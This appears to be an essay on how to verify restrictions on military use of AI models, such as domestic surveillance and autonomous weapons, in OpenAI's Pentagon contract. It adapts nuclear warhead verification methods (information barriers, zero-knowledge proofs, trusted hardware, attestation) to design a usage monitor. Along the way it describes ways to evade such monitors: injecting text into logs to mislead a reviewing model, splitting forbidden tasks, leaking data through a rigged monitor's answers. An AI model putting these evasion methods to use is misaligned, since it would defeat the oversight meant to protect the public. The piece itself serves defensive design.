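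OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot judge how this works without the full agreement. Even if the contract fixes a law's text, the government's interpretation of it can change. Government lawyers could write a secret opinion next year interpreting a 1978 statute to permit new activities.

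OpenAI could also apply its own interpretation by using the safety stack to block requests it considers forbidden. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but notes that nobody has explained which provision takes precedence if the stack blocks a lawful use. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

The two parties may not have understood the law in the same way when they signed. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, was asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, and she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Defense Department, collecting such data.

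A practical reason to write claims about facts instead of law is that two parties who disagree about the Fourth Amendment can still agree on whether a log entry contains a warrant number. The UK–Norway teams had a similar problem with interpretation in 2010, when the host's ambiguous description of a building caused misunderstandings about its purpose. In 2015 the UK–Norway Initiative recommended clear definitions of the terms used at a site, particularly when the host cannot discuss the details behind them.

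### The contract that outsiders could not identify

The full contract is still not public. In March, Mulligan told a member of the public, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clarify its meaning.

The Intercept then sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one document, a contract version numbered P00003, described models for national-security work with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both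 sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

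OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The denial is plausible, since contracts do go through drafts and OpenAI had said in February that it would not supply models with their guardrails off. But the only evidence that could settle the matter is the executed P00003, which neither party had produced when The Intercept published its report. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, as it disclosed in the article.)

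The released papers include the February 27 contract amendment, which covers classified networks. Its text on the same models and a section called "System Oversight" are entirely redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). That section may well contain the terms on monitoring, but outsiders cannot tell. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI, though it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its public red lines.

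If the government's own lawyer could not say for certain which version was in force, an outside inspector is unlikely to be able to. The parties could easily fix this by putting the checkable claims in a short unclassified annex, signed and dated, and giving the inspector a copy. The annex would not need to describe any operation.

### Four kinds of claim

A military customer could declare four kinds of facts: how the system is configured, what the requests and answers contain, what process surrounds them, and what legal authority covers each task.

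A configuration claim describes what is installed and what it connects to. A host might declare that a network runs one particular version of a model, that only listed units have accounts, that the model cannot query a certain database, and that no copy runs on an edge device such as a drone. Hosts should object least to declaring these facts, because they change slowly and reveal little about operations. But they don't show how people use a permitted system. An analyst who cannot connect the model to a database may still be able to paste in the records.

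Content claims are about what users asked and what the model answered. A host could declare, for example, that nobody asked the model to profile an identifiable person in the United States during a given month. Such claims are close to what the public cares about, but they concern the information the host most wants to keep secret. Content also does not reveal purpose, since a request to list everyone who visited an address looks the same whether the user is hunting a spy or a journalist's source. A user can also split a forbidden task into several requests that look harmless.

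In a process claim, the host declares that certain steps took place in a certain order, such as an officer recording a decision on each target after seeing the model's output and before a strike. The inspector needs to know only that the record exists and when it was made, so the target can stay secret. The record doesn't show how good the decision was. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each target the AI generated and described their role as "a stamp of approval". A host could declare how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a recommendation. An officer who approves everything within seconds is probably not exercising much judgment, but a slow review can be careless too.

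An authority claim is a claim that every task has a logged legal basis, such as a warrant number or the provision that permits a search. The log gives a later court or overseer something definite to examine, but it cannot show that the legal basis was sound. Laperruque recalls 2001 memos in which the Justice Department claimed the government could legally carry out dragnet surveillance of Americans. The department later revoked the memos as unsound, but until then a log citing them would have looked in order.

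### Two restrictions worked through

The table gives one possible claim of each kind for the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. The wording is illustrative and does not come from any known contract.

| Kind of claim | Domestic surveillance | Weapons without human control |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model has no connection to purchased data on Americans, and no intelligence agency has an account | No copy of the model runs on a weapon, and its output cannot reach a weapon's controls directly |
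| Content | Nobody asked the model to trace or profile a person or device in the United States | The model issued no instruction for a weapon to engage a target |
| Process | A second official approved each search about a US person before it ran | An officer recorded a decision on each target before the weapon's release |
| Authority | Each such search cites a warrant or a specific legal provision | Each weapon that uses the model's output has a record of senior approval or of its exemption |

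Suppose a military unit is preparing to deploy to an American city. An analyst uploads a purchased file of phone locations and asks the model which phones were at a protest and where they spend the night. The configuration claim is still true, because the analyst uploaded the file without connecting the model to a database. The process claim may also hold if the software searches for names, since the file contains only device numbers. The analyst can satisfy the authority claim by entering a legal provision that a department lawyer has approved, whether or not a court would agree with the lawyer.

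Only the content claim fails, and only because it mentions devices as well as people. The most useful claims about surveillance therefore describe an operation on data, such as linking one device's locations over several days, without using the word "surveillance" or requiring proof of intent. But such a claim would also catch legitimate work, such as a search for a missing soldier. It would be more realistic for the host to declare how many of these operations took place and that each had an approval and a legal basis. Tillipman suggests something similar when she writes that controls could treat foreseeable incidental results as "regulated events".

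Suppose a model in a data centre reads drone video and produces a ranked list of targets. An officer approves the list, and the integrator's software passes it to the weapons. The content claim is still true, because a ranking is not an instruction to fire. The authority claim can probably be checked from existing paperwork, because Directive 3000.09 requires a written determination when the department exempts a weapon from senior review, both before development and before fielding. Neither claim shows whether the officer considered the targets.

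The process claim matters most here. An officer who approves 40 targets with one click has recorded a decision, so the claim has to specify whether each target needs a separate decision. The records are likely to be in the integrator's or the military's software, so a provider would not find them even if it could read every prompt.

### Does keeping the model in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

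OpenAI's argument that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model at the edge depends on a claim about where the model runs. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon that makes its own decisions on a battlefield has to carry its model on board, because an enemy could easily cut a connection to a distant data centre.

Anthropic had already rejected a similar compromise, an unnamed person familiar with the negotiations told The Atlantic, according to the news site Hvylya. Anthropic reportedly concluded that modern military systems no longer clearly separate cloud from edge, and that the distinction was "less a wall and more of a gradient". The objection has merit, even though Anthropic was OpenAI's rival and had just lost the contract.

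OpenAI's argument works best for a drone that must react to events while someone jams its radio. It is weaker for a fixed air-defence site, which can have a protected cable to a data centre. The Pentagon's directive already addresses networked defences in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places, though it does not specify where the software would run. A model could also choose the targets before launch and leave the rest of the flight to much simpler software on the drone. In either case, the large model would stay in the cloud. Delay still supports OpenAI's argument, since a large language model in a distant building seems a poor choice for intercepting a missile when only seconds remain.

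The cloud limit also applies only to models supplied under the contract. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* discusses a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that used OpenAI's open-source models, which others can run on their own machines. OpenAI told Bloomberg in February that this use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker, a former OpenAI employee, found that the policy could be read in several ways. It was unclear, for example, whether a tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands helps to build a weapon, or whether OpenAI may consider the model separately from the weapon system around it.

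The term "fully autonomous" is unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A definition that covers only weapons carrying their own model would make OpenAI's argument true almost automatically, but would leave out a data-centre model that picks targets for a swarm.

"No edge devices" is still worth declaring because it is specific and rules out one important use. But it does not justify OpenAI's broader assurance that its models cannot power autonomous weapons. To support that assurance, the host would also have to declare that no output from the data centre reaches a weapon without a recorded human decision, and let somebody check the records.

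## Designing a monitor that reveals only an agreed answer

A log that shows whether an officer approved each target also shows the targets, so a military customer will not give it to a provider. Nuclear weapons laboratories faced the same problem with radiation readings, and since the late 1980s they have worked on information barriers to solve it.

### From a gamma-ray spectrum to a green light

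Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a spectrum, which plots how many rays arrive at each energy, can reveal a good deal about the material. In July 1989 Soviet scientists let an American team place a detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and run it for around 20 minutes. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reports that the spectrum showed which isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) the warhead contained and how enriched its uranium was. It also indicated that the uranium had come from reactor fuel. The spectrum apparently revealed no sensitive design details, possibly because the team took only one reading.

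Britain and Norway began work on their information barrier in 2007. They built two prototypes to a common design, one in each country, as Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, recounts. The prototypes in the 2009 exercise only had to recognise the stand-in for plutonium. The later version examines real plutonium:

1. The host's staff place a germanium detector beside the closed container. Germanium can separate gamma rays of nearly equal energy, which helps because plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit some rays that are very close together.
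2. A control unit sorts the rays by energy, and its software looks for the peaks that indicate plutonium.
3. From the peaks, the software estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in weapons-grade material.
4. The software compares the ratio with a threshold that both sides agreed in advance.
5. The unit shows a green light if the ratio is above the threshold and a red light if it is not.

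The host may regard the exact ratio as secret, but a green light reveals only that the ratio is above a number everyone already knew. The procedure also has to delete the spectrum, because a barrier that kept its readings would store the secret in a portable device. The UK-Norway Initiative's 2015 paper does not explain how the deletion would work.

In the autumn of 2012, the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotope ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised reference samples. The 2015 paper reports that the team used the results to evaluate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory,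 but it doesn't give the rates. Even if those rates were good, the chance of an error in the field would be hard to judge, because an item just above the threshold is much more likely to get the wrong light than one far above it, and nobody outside the host's team knows the true ratio.

The team published its algorithm, so others could look for faults in it without seeing anything secret. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues applied it again to plutonium data from the project. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks, and they thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether other radioactive sources could spoof the result. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit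 and colleagues found that the method's results on spent reactor fuel agreed well with those of a standard analysis program, apart from some discrepancies that other radioactive substances partly explained. Outsiders could look for faults in an AI monitor in the same way if the parties published its method and kept only the logs secret.

### Agreed properties or a trusted example

The UK–Norway barrier performs an attribute check, which tests whether an item has certain agreed properties. The alternative is a template check, which compares the item with a trusted example to see if they match.

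The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002, used attribute measurements. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe the system that Russian scientists designed for it with American support. The system used a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector to check three attributes: that plutonium was present, that there were more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) specified an American system with the same two kinds of detector. The Russian system was unfinished when the initiative ended, and its builders first demonstrated it to a joint audience in June 2009.

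Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties fix the thresholds for an attribute check, the host knows exactly which diversions will go unnoticed. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, a host could take 1.9 kilograms out of a 4-kilogram component and still pass.

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 successfully used a simple comparison with a known example. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, so inspectors had to check that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 did not contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the neutron patterns outside the canister differed. Inspectors counted neutrons at agreed points and compared the pattern with earlier reference measurements. The counts were too coarse to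 reveal a warhead's design, so the inspectors needed no information barrier.

Warhead templates contain more detail, though not always much more. Sandia National Laboratories' template system reduces a gamma-ray spectrum to 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). The system derives from one that an American weapons plant has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers. In a blind test, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes.

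But a template is itself secret, and someone has to store it between inspections. A match also proves nothing if the reference item was a fake. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference item, or "golden warhead," at random from those on deployed missiles. A US Energy Department study in 1997 proposed that inspectors pick several items of the same declared type and let a computer check that the items' readings agreed, without either side seeing the data. The computer would store the average as the template, under two locks so that neither side could open it alone.

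Templates suit AI models better than they suit warheads. Two copies of a model are identical to the last bit, so a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, either matches or does not. The provider made the original, so it already has an authentic copy to compare against. A hash would therefore be a good check on the claim that a network runs one particular version, though the provider would still need proof that the hash came from the model actually running.

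A template would work badly for checking how people use the model. The host would have to supply a reference month of logs, and the inspector would have to trust the host's claim that nobody broke the restriction that month. Honest use also changes over time, especially when a war begins. A usage monitor therefore has to look for agreed attributes, such as a search about an American with no recorded approval, and it still has the problem that the host knows what the rule leaves out.

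### Comparing two warheads without recording the secret

A barrier still holds the secret, so faulty or rigged electronics could leak it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all, so they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They illustrate it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, because if Alice had rigged a single pair, he had a nine-in-ten chance of finding it. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob counts again, and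 if the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. He cannot work out what that number was, because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets.

The warhead version, which the three published in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaces marbles with neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a bank of detectors, which would normally record something like an X-ray picture. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. If a detector behind a genuine warhead would count T neutrons, the host preloads it with N − T, where N is the same for every detector. After the exposure, its total is (N − T) + T = N. Every detector behind a matching item has this same total, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a flat pattern with no trace of the design. In the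 simulations, N was 5,000, and the random variation would have been about 71 counts, or 1.4 per cent.

A dishonest host could try to preload one set of detectors with the negative of a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item. A cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1-in-32 chance over five rounds, which Glaser (2015) rounds to 95 per cent confidence. In 2012, simulations of an earlier version that used random preloads detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead.

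*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the comparison with real neutrons. The detectors contained a superheated emulsion, in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The test objects were arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and the system could confirm that two of them were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, but did not involve a warhead or an opponent trying to cheat.

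The design stays secret only if the item matches the reference. If they differ, the pattern is no longer flat and the inspector sees some of the difference. A host that presented a genuine warhead at the wrong angle could accidentally reveal part of its design.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a 2019 experiment that dealt with leakage differently. The host puts an extra filter in the beam, so the inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the filter and the object. With 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter, that upper limit is too loose to help them. The designer of an AI monitor should be able to state a similar limit on what an inspector could learn.

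Preloading does not work for AI logs. No two months of requests are alike, so subtracting one month from another would not leave a flat result. The military also needs its logs, so the secret has to exist somewhere. An AI monitor will therefore look more like the UK–Norway barrier, at least at first.

### An AI reviewer inside the network

A monitor could, for example, check the claim that a second official approved every search about a person in the United States before it ran. The integrator's software logs each request, answer and approval. Inside the classified network, a classifier picks out the requests that trace or profile a person or device in the United States. An ordinary program without AI then checks that each of these requests has an approval timestamped before it. The result is "exceptions found" if any approval is missing or late, and "no exceptions found" otherwise. An officer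 carries that result to the unclassified side, and the monitor deletes its working notes. Part of this system already exists, since the version of Claude for national-security customers records a risk score for each prompt.

The design should give the AI as little of the decision as possible. Comparing two times is easy to get right and to inspect, whereas deciding whether a request profiles someone requires judgment.

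The Trilateral Initiative's machine showed users only the agreed answer in secure mode, but it also had an "open mode" that let them see the underlying measurements on unclassified samples. An AI monitor could likewise show its full reasoning on invented logs, so that the inspector could study its mistakes before the monitor was used on real ones.

Anthropic's Clio is probably the closest civilian precedent. The company introduced it in December 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system drops groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions and totals. Clio shows that a model can turn a huge number of private conversations into a short report. But Anthropic runs it on its own servers and chooses the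 questions, and the privacy depends partly on models following instructions. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a successor called Urania, which adds a mathematical privacy guarantee but gives somewhat less detail.

Both systems detect common patterns, but an inspector would often be looking for something rare, such as one forbidden dossier among a million requests. A minimum group size removes such cases.

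A reviewing model could instead read every entry and report its answer, after which an operator could delete its working memory. Torland could censor its inspectors' notes in 2009 but could not erase what they remembered. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed using a capable model as a trusted go-between in this way, provided that it kept nothing between tasks and that strict rules governed its inputs and outputs. Erasure should be unusually easy to arrange here, because the host wants it and controls the machine. However, the inspector could not question a deleted reviewer about a strange answer, so it would help to keep the original log inside the network under two locks, as the Energy Department study suggested for templates.

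Users can also try to fool the monitor. If they know that a model reads the log, they can write a line telling the model that a search is part of a training exercise. Stray radioactive sources can spoof the UK–Norway barrier, but written claims can't, because it doesn't read text. The risk of such claims is another reason to have a simple program check approvals.

### How much the answers give away

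Suppose the monitor gives one yes/no answer a day. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a year's answers carry at most 365 bits, about as much as 46 characters of plain text. If exceptions occur at random on one day in a hundred, the answers are mostly predictable, and a year's answers carry about 30 bits.

The limit of 365 bits holds only if "yes" and "no" are the only possible signals. A missing report is a third signal and raises the limit to about 579 bits. The timing of a report could carry still more, so the officer should release the answer at a fixed hour. Even within the 365-bit limit, a rigged monitor could leak a 256-bit encryption key through its answers in less than nine months, but about half of those answers would be false alarms, and the host would notice.

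The number of bits revealed does not measure the harm, since a single answer to "did the model rank more than 500 targets today?" could warn an enemy that an attack was coming. The parties should ask about exceptions to the rule, because asking about the amount of work would reveal the pace of operations. They could also hide the timing by delaying the answer or giving it monthly, and monthly answers would cut the limit to 12 bits a year.

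An inspector who can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers is much more dangerous. Suppose an operation concerns a single place in a country the size of Iran, which covers about 1.6 million square kilometres. By asking whether the place is in the northern half, then whether it is in the eastern half of what remains, and continuing to halve the area, the inspector could narrow it to about 1.6 square kilometres in 20 answers. Two questions that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. If the inspector asks whether any unit made an unapproved search and the answer is yes, then asks the same question with one unit left out and the answer is no, the omitted unit made the search.

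Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, includes the same risk among the lessons that Britain and Norway drew from their 2009 exercise. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore fix the whole list of questions before deployment, in the same annex as the claims, and let the host study what the answers would reveal when combined. Any new question would need a new agreement.

A plain yes/no answer cannot distinguish one clerical slip from 500 secret dossiers. To give a better idea of scale, the monitor could release a count but withhold it below some threshold, or it could release a count with random noise added. The table shows what an inspector would see on four days, with a threshold of 10 and a modest amount of noise.

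| Exceptions that day | Yes/no answer | Count, withheld below 10 | Noisy count, on about 80 per cent of such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Withheld | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | Yes | Withheld | 0 to 2 |
| 12 | Yes | 12 | 11 to 13 |
| 500 | Yes | 500 | 499 to 501 |

Statistical offices withhold small counts because they may identify somebody. Withholding them would not work for a usage restriction, because a single unapproved dossier is a breach. A threshold of 10 would in effect allow nine unapproved dossiers a day, just as the 2-kilogram threshold allowed a host to remove some plutonium. An exact count also reveals more, since a daily number between 0 and 1,023 can carry 10 bits, or 3,650 bits a year.

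The noisy count uses differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect a published result. At the setting in the table, adding or removing one log entry changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most about 2.7. An inspector could not prove a single breach from such a number, because on a day with no exceptions the monitor would still publish 1 or more about 27 per cent of the time. But the noise tends to cancel out over a long period. The year's total would typically be off by about 26, so one exception every day would stand out, but ten in the whole year would not.

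The noise protects individual entries, but a military secret may involve many entries. If an operation raises the daily count from 50 to 1,000, noise of one or two would not hide it. Enough noise to hide the operation would also hide most breaches.

For both of the disputed restrictions, a monthly yes/no answer to a fixed list of questions about exceptions seems the best starting point. The host can calculate a low limit on how much information the answer reveals, and the inspector learns of even a single breach if the monitor catches it. After a "yes", people with clearances can investigate the scale and the reasons.

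### Proof that a classifier ran

The inspector still needs evidence that the host ran the agreed classifier on the log. Zero-knowledge proofs can help, this time in their original digital form. The host first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that binds it to the log's contents without revealing them. It then runs the classifier and produces a short mathematical proof that this classifier, applied to that log, gives the stated result. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer outside the network without seeing the log.

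Such proofs take a lot of computation because the prover has to encode the model's arithmetic in a form that another computer can check. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, one machine could prove about 96 results a day, far too few for a busy network. Newer systems are probably faster, and a small classifier needs much less work than a model of that size.

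The host could commit to every result and then prove only those that the inspector picked at random. Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 entries a day and the inspector picks 96. If the host falsified 5 per cent of the results, the inspector would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it that day. If the host falsified one result a day, the chance would be only about 1 per cent a day but 97 per cent over a year.

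*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) applies homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it. In principle, a similar system could let a machine outside the host's control analyse an encrypted log, but military customers might still refuse to let the log leave the network in any form.

Neither technique shows that the classifier made the right decision. A proof of inference confirms that the arithmetic was correct. If an analyst uploads a file of phone locations labelled as sensor data, and a classifier trained to look for names marks the request as permitted, the proof would still be valid, as would the proof for every similar request. It would also be valid if someone had left the request out of the log before the host committed to the log.

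The same gap exists with warheads, since a perfectly accurate information barrier would still turn green for weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a bomb. Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012), in *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, trained neural networks as a possible barrier on more than 400 spectra. At least the link between plutonium and its gamma rays is a law of nature, whereas a classifier for "profiling" depends on examples its developers chose, and analysts may later describe the same search in new words.

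The parties have to measure the classifier's accuracy separately, by testing it on cases with known answers. The tests should include people who are trying to cheat. In 1967, inspectors in an American field test called FT-34 assessed 72 weapons, 32 of which were fakes. Inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half correctly, and those with the most access got about 80 per cent right. In a separate part of the test, the organisers tried to deceive the inspectors in 80 measurements of plutonium or uranium, and the inspectors noticed at most three of these attempts.

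An AI monitor needs a test as harsh as that one. The inspector could write forbidden requests and have the host plant them in the log at times the monitor's operators did not know. Without a clearance, though, the inspector would have to guess how a real analyst words a request. The host could write more realistic requests, but it might choose ones it expected the classifier to catch. Using both sets would be better than using either alone. The parties could publish the share of planted requests that the monitor missed without revealing any real ones.

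## Making monitoring equipment that both sides can trust

A result such as a green light or "no exceptions found" keeps the host's secrets safe, but it is easy to fake. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a party that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light". The host, in turn, worries that equipment an inspector has handled could contain a hidden sensor. Anderson and colleagues thought that the host might install an override that always gives a favourable answer, and that the inspector might bypass the part that removes secrets from the output.

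The inspector must authenticate the equipment, which means proving that it reports truthfully, and the host must certify it, which means proving that it leaks nothing. Each is fairly easy alone. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain that doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to inspect the equipment in private. If the inspector goes last, the host can't rule out that the inspector added a sensor, and if the host goes last, the inspector can't rule out that the host added an override. More rounds of inspection don't solve this, because one side still has to go last.

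The three, who worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, saw two reasons for a host to take the inspector's needs seriously. Most arms treaties are reciprocal, so the host will later be an inspector itself, and either side can veto a design it dislikes. Neither reason applies well to military AI. The Pentagon is unlikely to inspect a provider under the same rules, and if a provider refuses to sell, the Pentagon has other suppliers. The provider's best chance to get authentication into the design is therefore before it signs a contract.

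### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both sides to gain confidence in the same device. The two sides design it together, and each keeps an identical reference copy. The host then certifies several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home and dismantle, and the two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares. Finally, they test the chosen device together at the host's site and use it. The host is the last to examine the device privately, but it does so before it knows which copy the inspector will choose.

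Suppose there are ten copies of a monitoring device, and the inspector uses one and dismantles three. A host that rigs all ten is certain to be caught, assuming the inspector can recognise a rigged device. Rigging fewer lowers the risk of being caught, but also the chance that the inspector will use a rigged copy. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it about a 13 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and finds the three dismantled ones clean. There is also a 53 per cent chance that the inspector dismantles at least one rigged copy.

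These odds hold only if nobody swaps the devices. The host has to guard them between certification and use, and the inspector has to keep track of them once they are selected. MacArthur and colleagues concede that people often invoke random selection without a good understanding of how it works in practice. They also found testing at the host's site difficult, because the test needs kilograms of the host's own plutonium or uranium, and the host would probably know which sample was in the machine. An AI monitor is easier to test, since an inspector can invent thousands of log entries with almost no effort.

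The UK–Norway information barrier made random checks cheaper by using modules built from ordinary commercial parts. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module before use, then examine the one removed. Even after a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret reading. A similar rule would have to apply to AI servers. The military will not let a server's memory or storage leave once the server has read a classified log, so the inspector has to choose which servers to dismantle before then. Dismantling several AI servers would also cost far more than dismantling a battery-powered detector. The parties might save money by selecting only the parts that most affect whether the monitor can be trusted, such as the security chip and the network card.

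The Los Alamos proposal also bars either side from putting a "black box" into the design, meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. The lists of good design principles for authentication and certification are nearly the same. Under both, equipment should be simple, modular and fully documented, do only one job, and hold no secrets when switched off.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a device in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own unit to receive the unclassified result. The host knows no foreign circuit is near its secrets, and the inspector knows what the program is meant to do. But the inspector still needs evidence that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully.

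Software raises a similar problem, because an inspector who approves a program's code must also trust the compiler, the tool that translates the human-readable language programmers usually write in into instructions a chip can run. The UK-Norway Initiative wrote the same plutonium analysis program in two languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which is closer to the chip's own instructions and needs only a simpler translator called an assembler. Using assembly code removes the need to trust a compiler, but it is harder to read, so an inspector can more easily overlook a mistake.

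The initiative did not choose a preferred option in 2015. Anderson and colleagues report that British weapons scientists favoured short, purpose-written software that both sides develop together, preferably in a programming language such as Ada that permits mathematical proof. The initiative described the barrier as a research tool and expected difficulties in using it operationally.

### A detector built around a 1970s chip

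Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both sides. They blamed distrust of the electronics. For example, one earlier American system ran Windows XP, and their own first prototype used a modern chip running Linux.

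Their second prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer with a 1970s processor called the MOS 6502. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors, so it may be the best-understood processor in the world.

Old chips are useful here because they have so little computing power that it would be extremely hard to hide a switch in the software. It is also implausible that anyone making a chip forty years ago planted a flaw to defeat a weapons detector that nobody had yet designed.

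The prototype compares an object with a trusted template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two or three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. For each band, it squares the difference between the measured count and the template's count, then divides the result by the template's count. It adds the 12 results, and the object passes if the total is below a threshold that the two sides would negotiate.

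Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured 150 more times. A threshold of 100 clearly separated the two sets. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly the same as two pages of ordinary text.

These were small laboratory sources, not warheads. The computer also needed two new circuit boards, one with a ready-made power module that an inspector would have to trust or replace. The 6502 is still in production, so the inspector would need to confirm that a given chip was old or matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chip with X-rays.

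A 6502 could not run a language model. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed, a million times the size of the detector's program, and nobody can predict what it will do by reading its parameters. But a very simple chip could perform an AI monitor's last step, which is to check the approval times of the flagged requests and display the answer. The host could then certify this output step without having to understand the classifier. The inspector would still need to know that the agreed classifier had flagged the requests.

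### How a server can prove what it is running

Attestation gives the inspector part of that assurance. It is a signed statement, produced by hardware, of exactly which software a machine is running. It usually goes with confidential computing, in which a processor sets aside a sealed area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what is inside. On a classified network, the process could work as follows:

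1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in the chip, designed so that nobody can extract it, and provides a public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the server starts, it computes a digest, or hash, of its basic software before running it. The chip records these digests where later software cannot overwrite them.
3. The software loads the model, the classifier and their settings, and computes a digest of each.
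4. An officer enters a new random number that the inspector has chosen. Including it in the statement prevents the host from presenting an old one.
5. The chip signs the digests, the random number and the monitor's answer together.
6. The officer carries the signed statement out, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the digests with the values that both sides approved.

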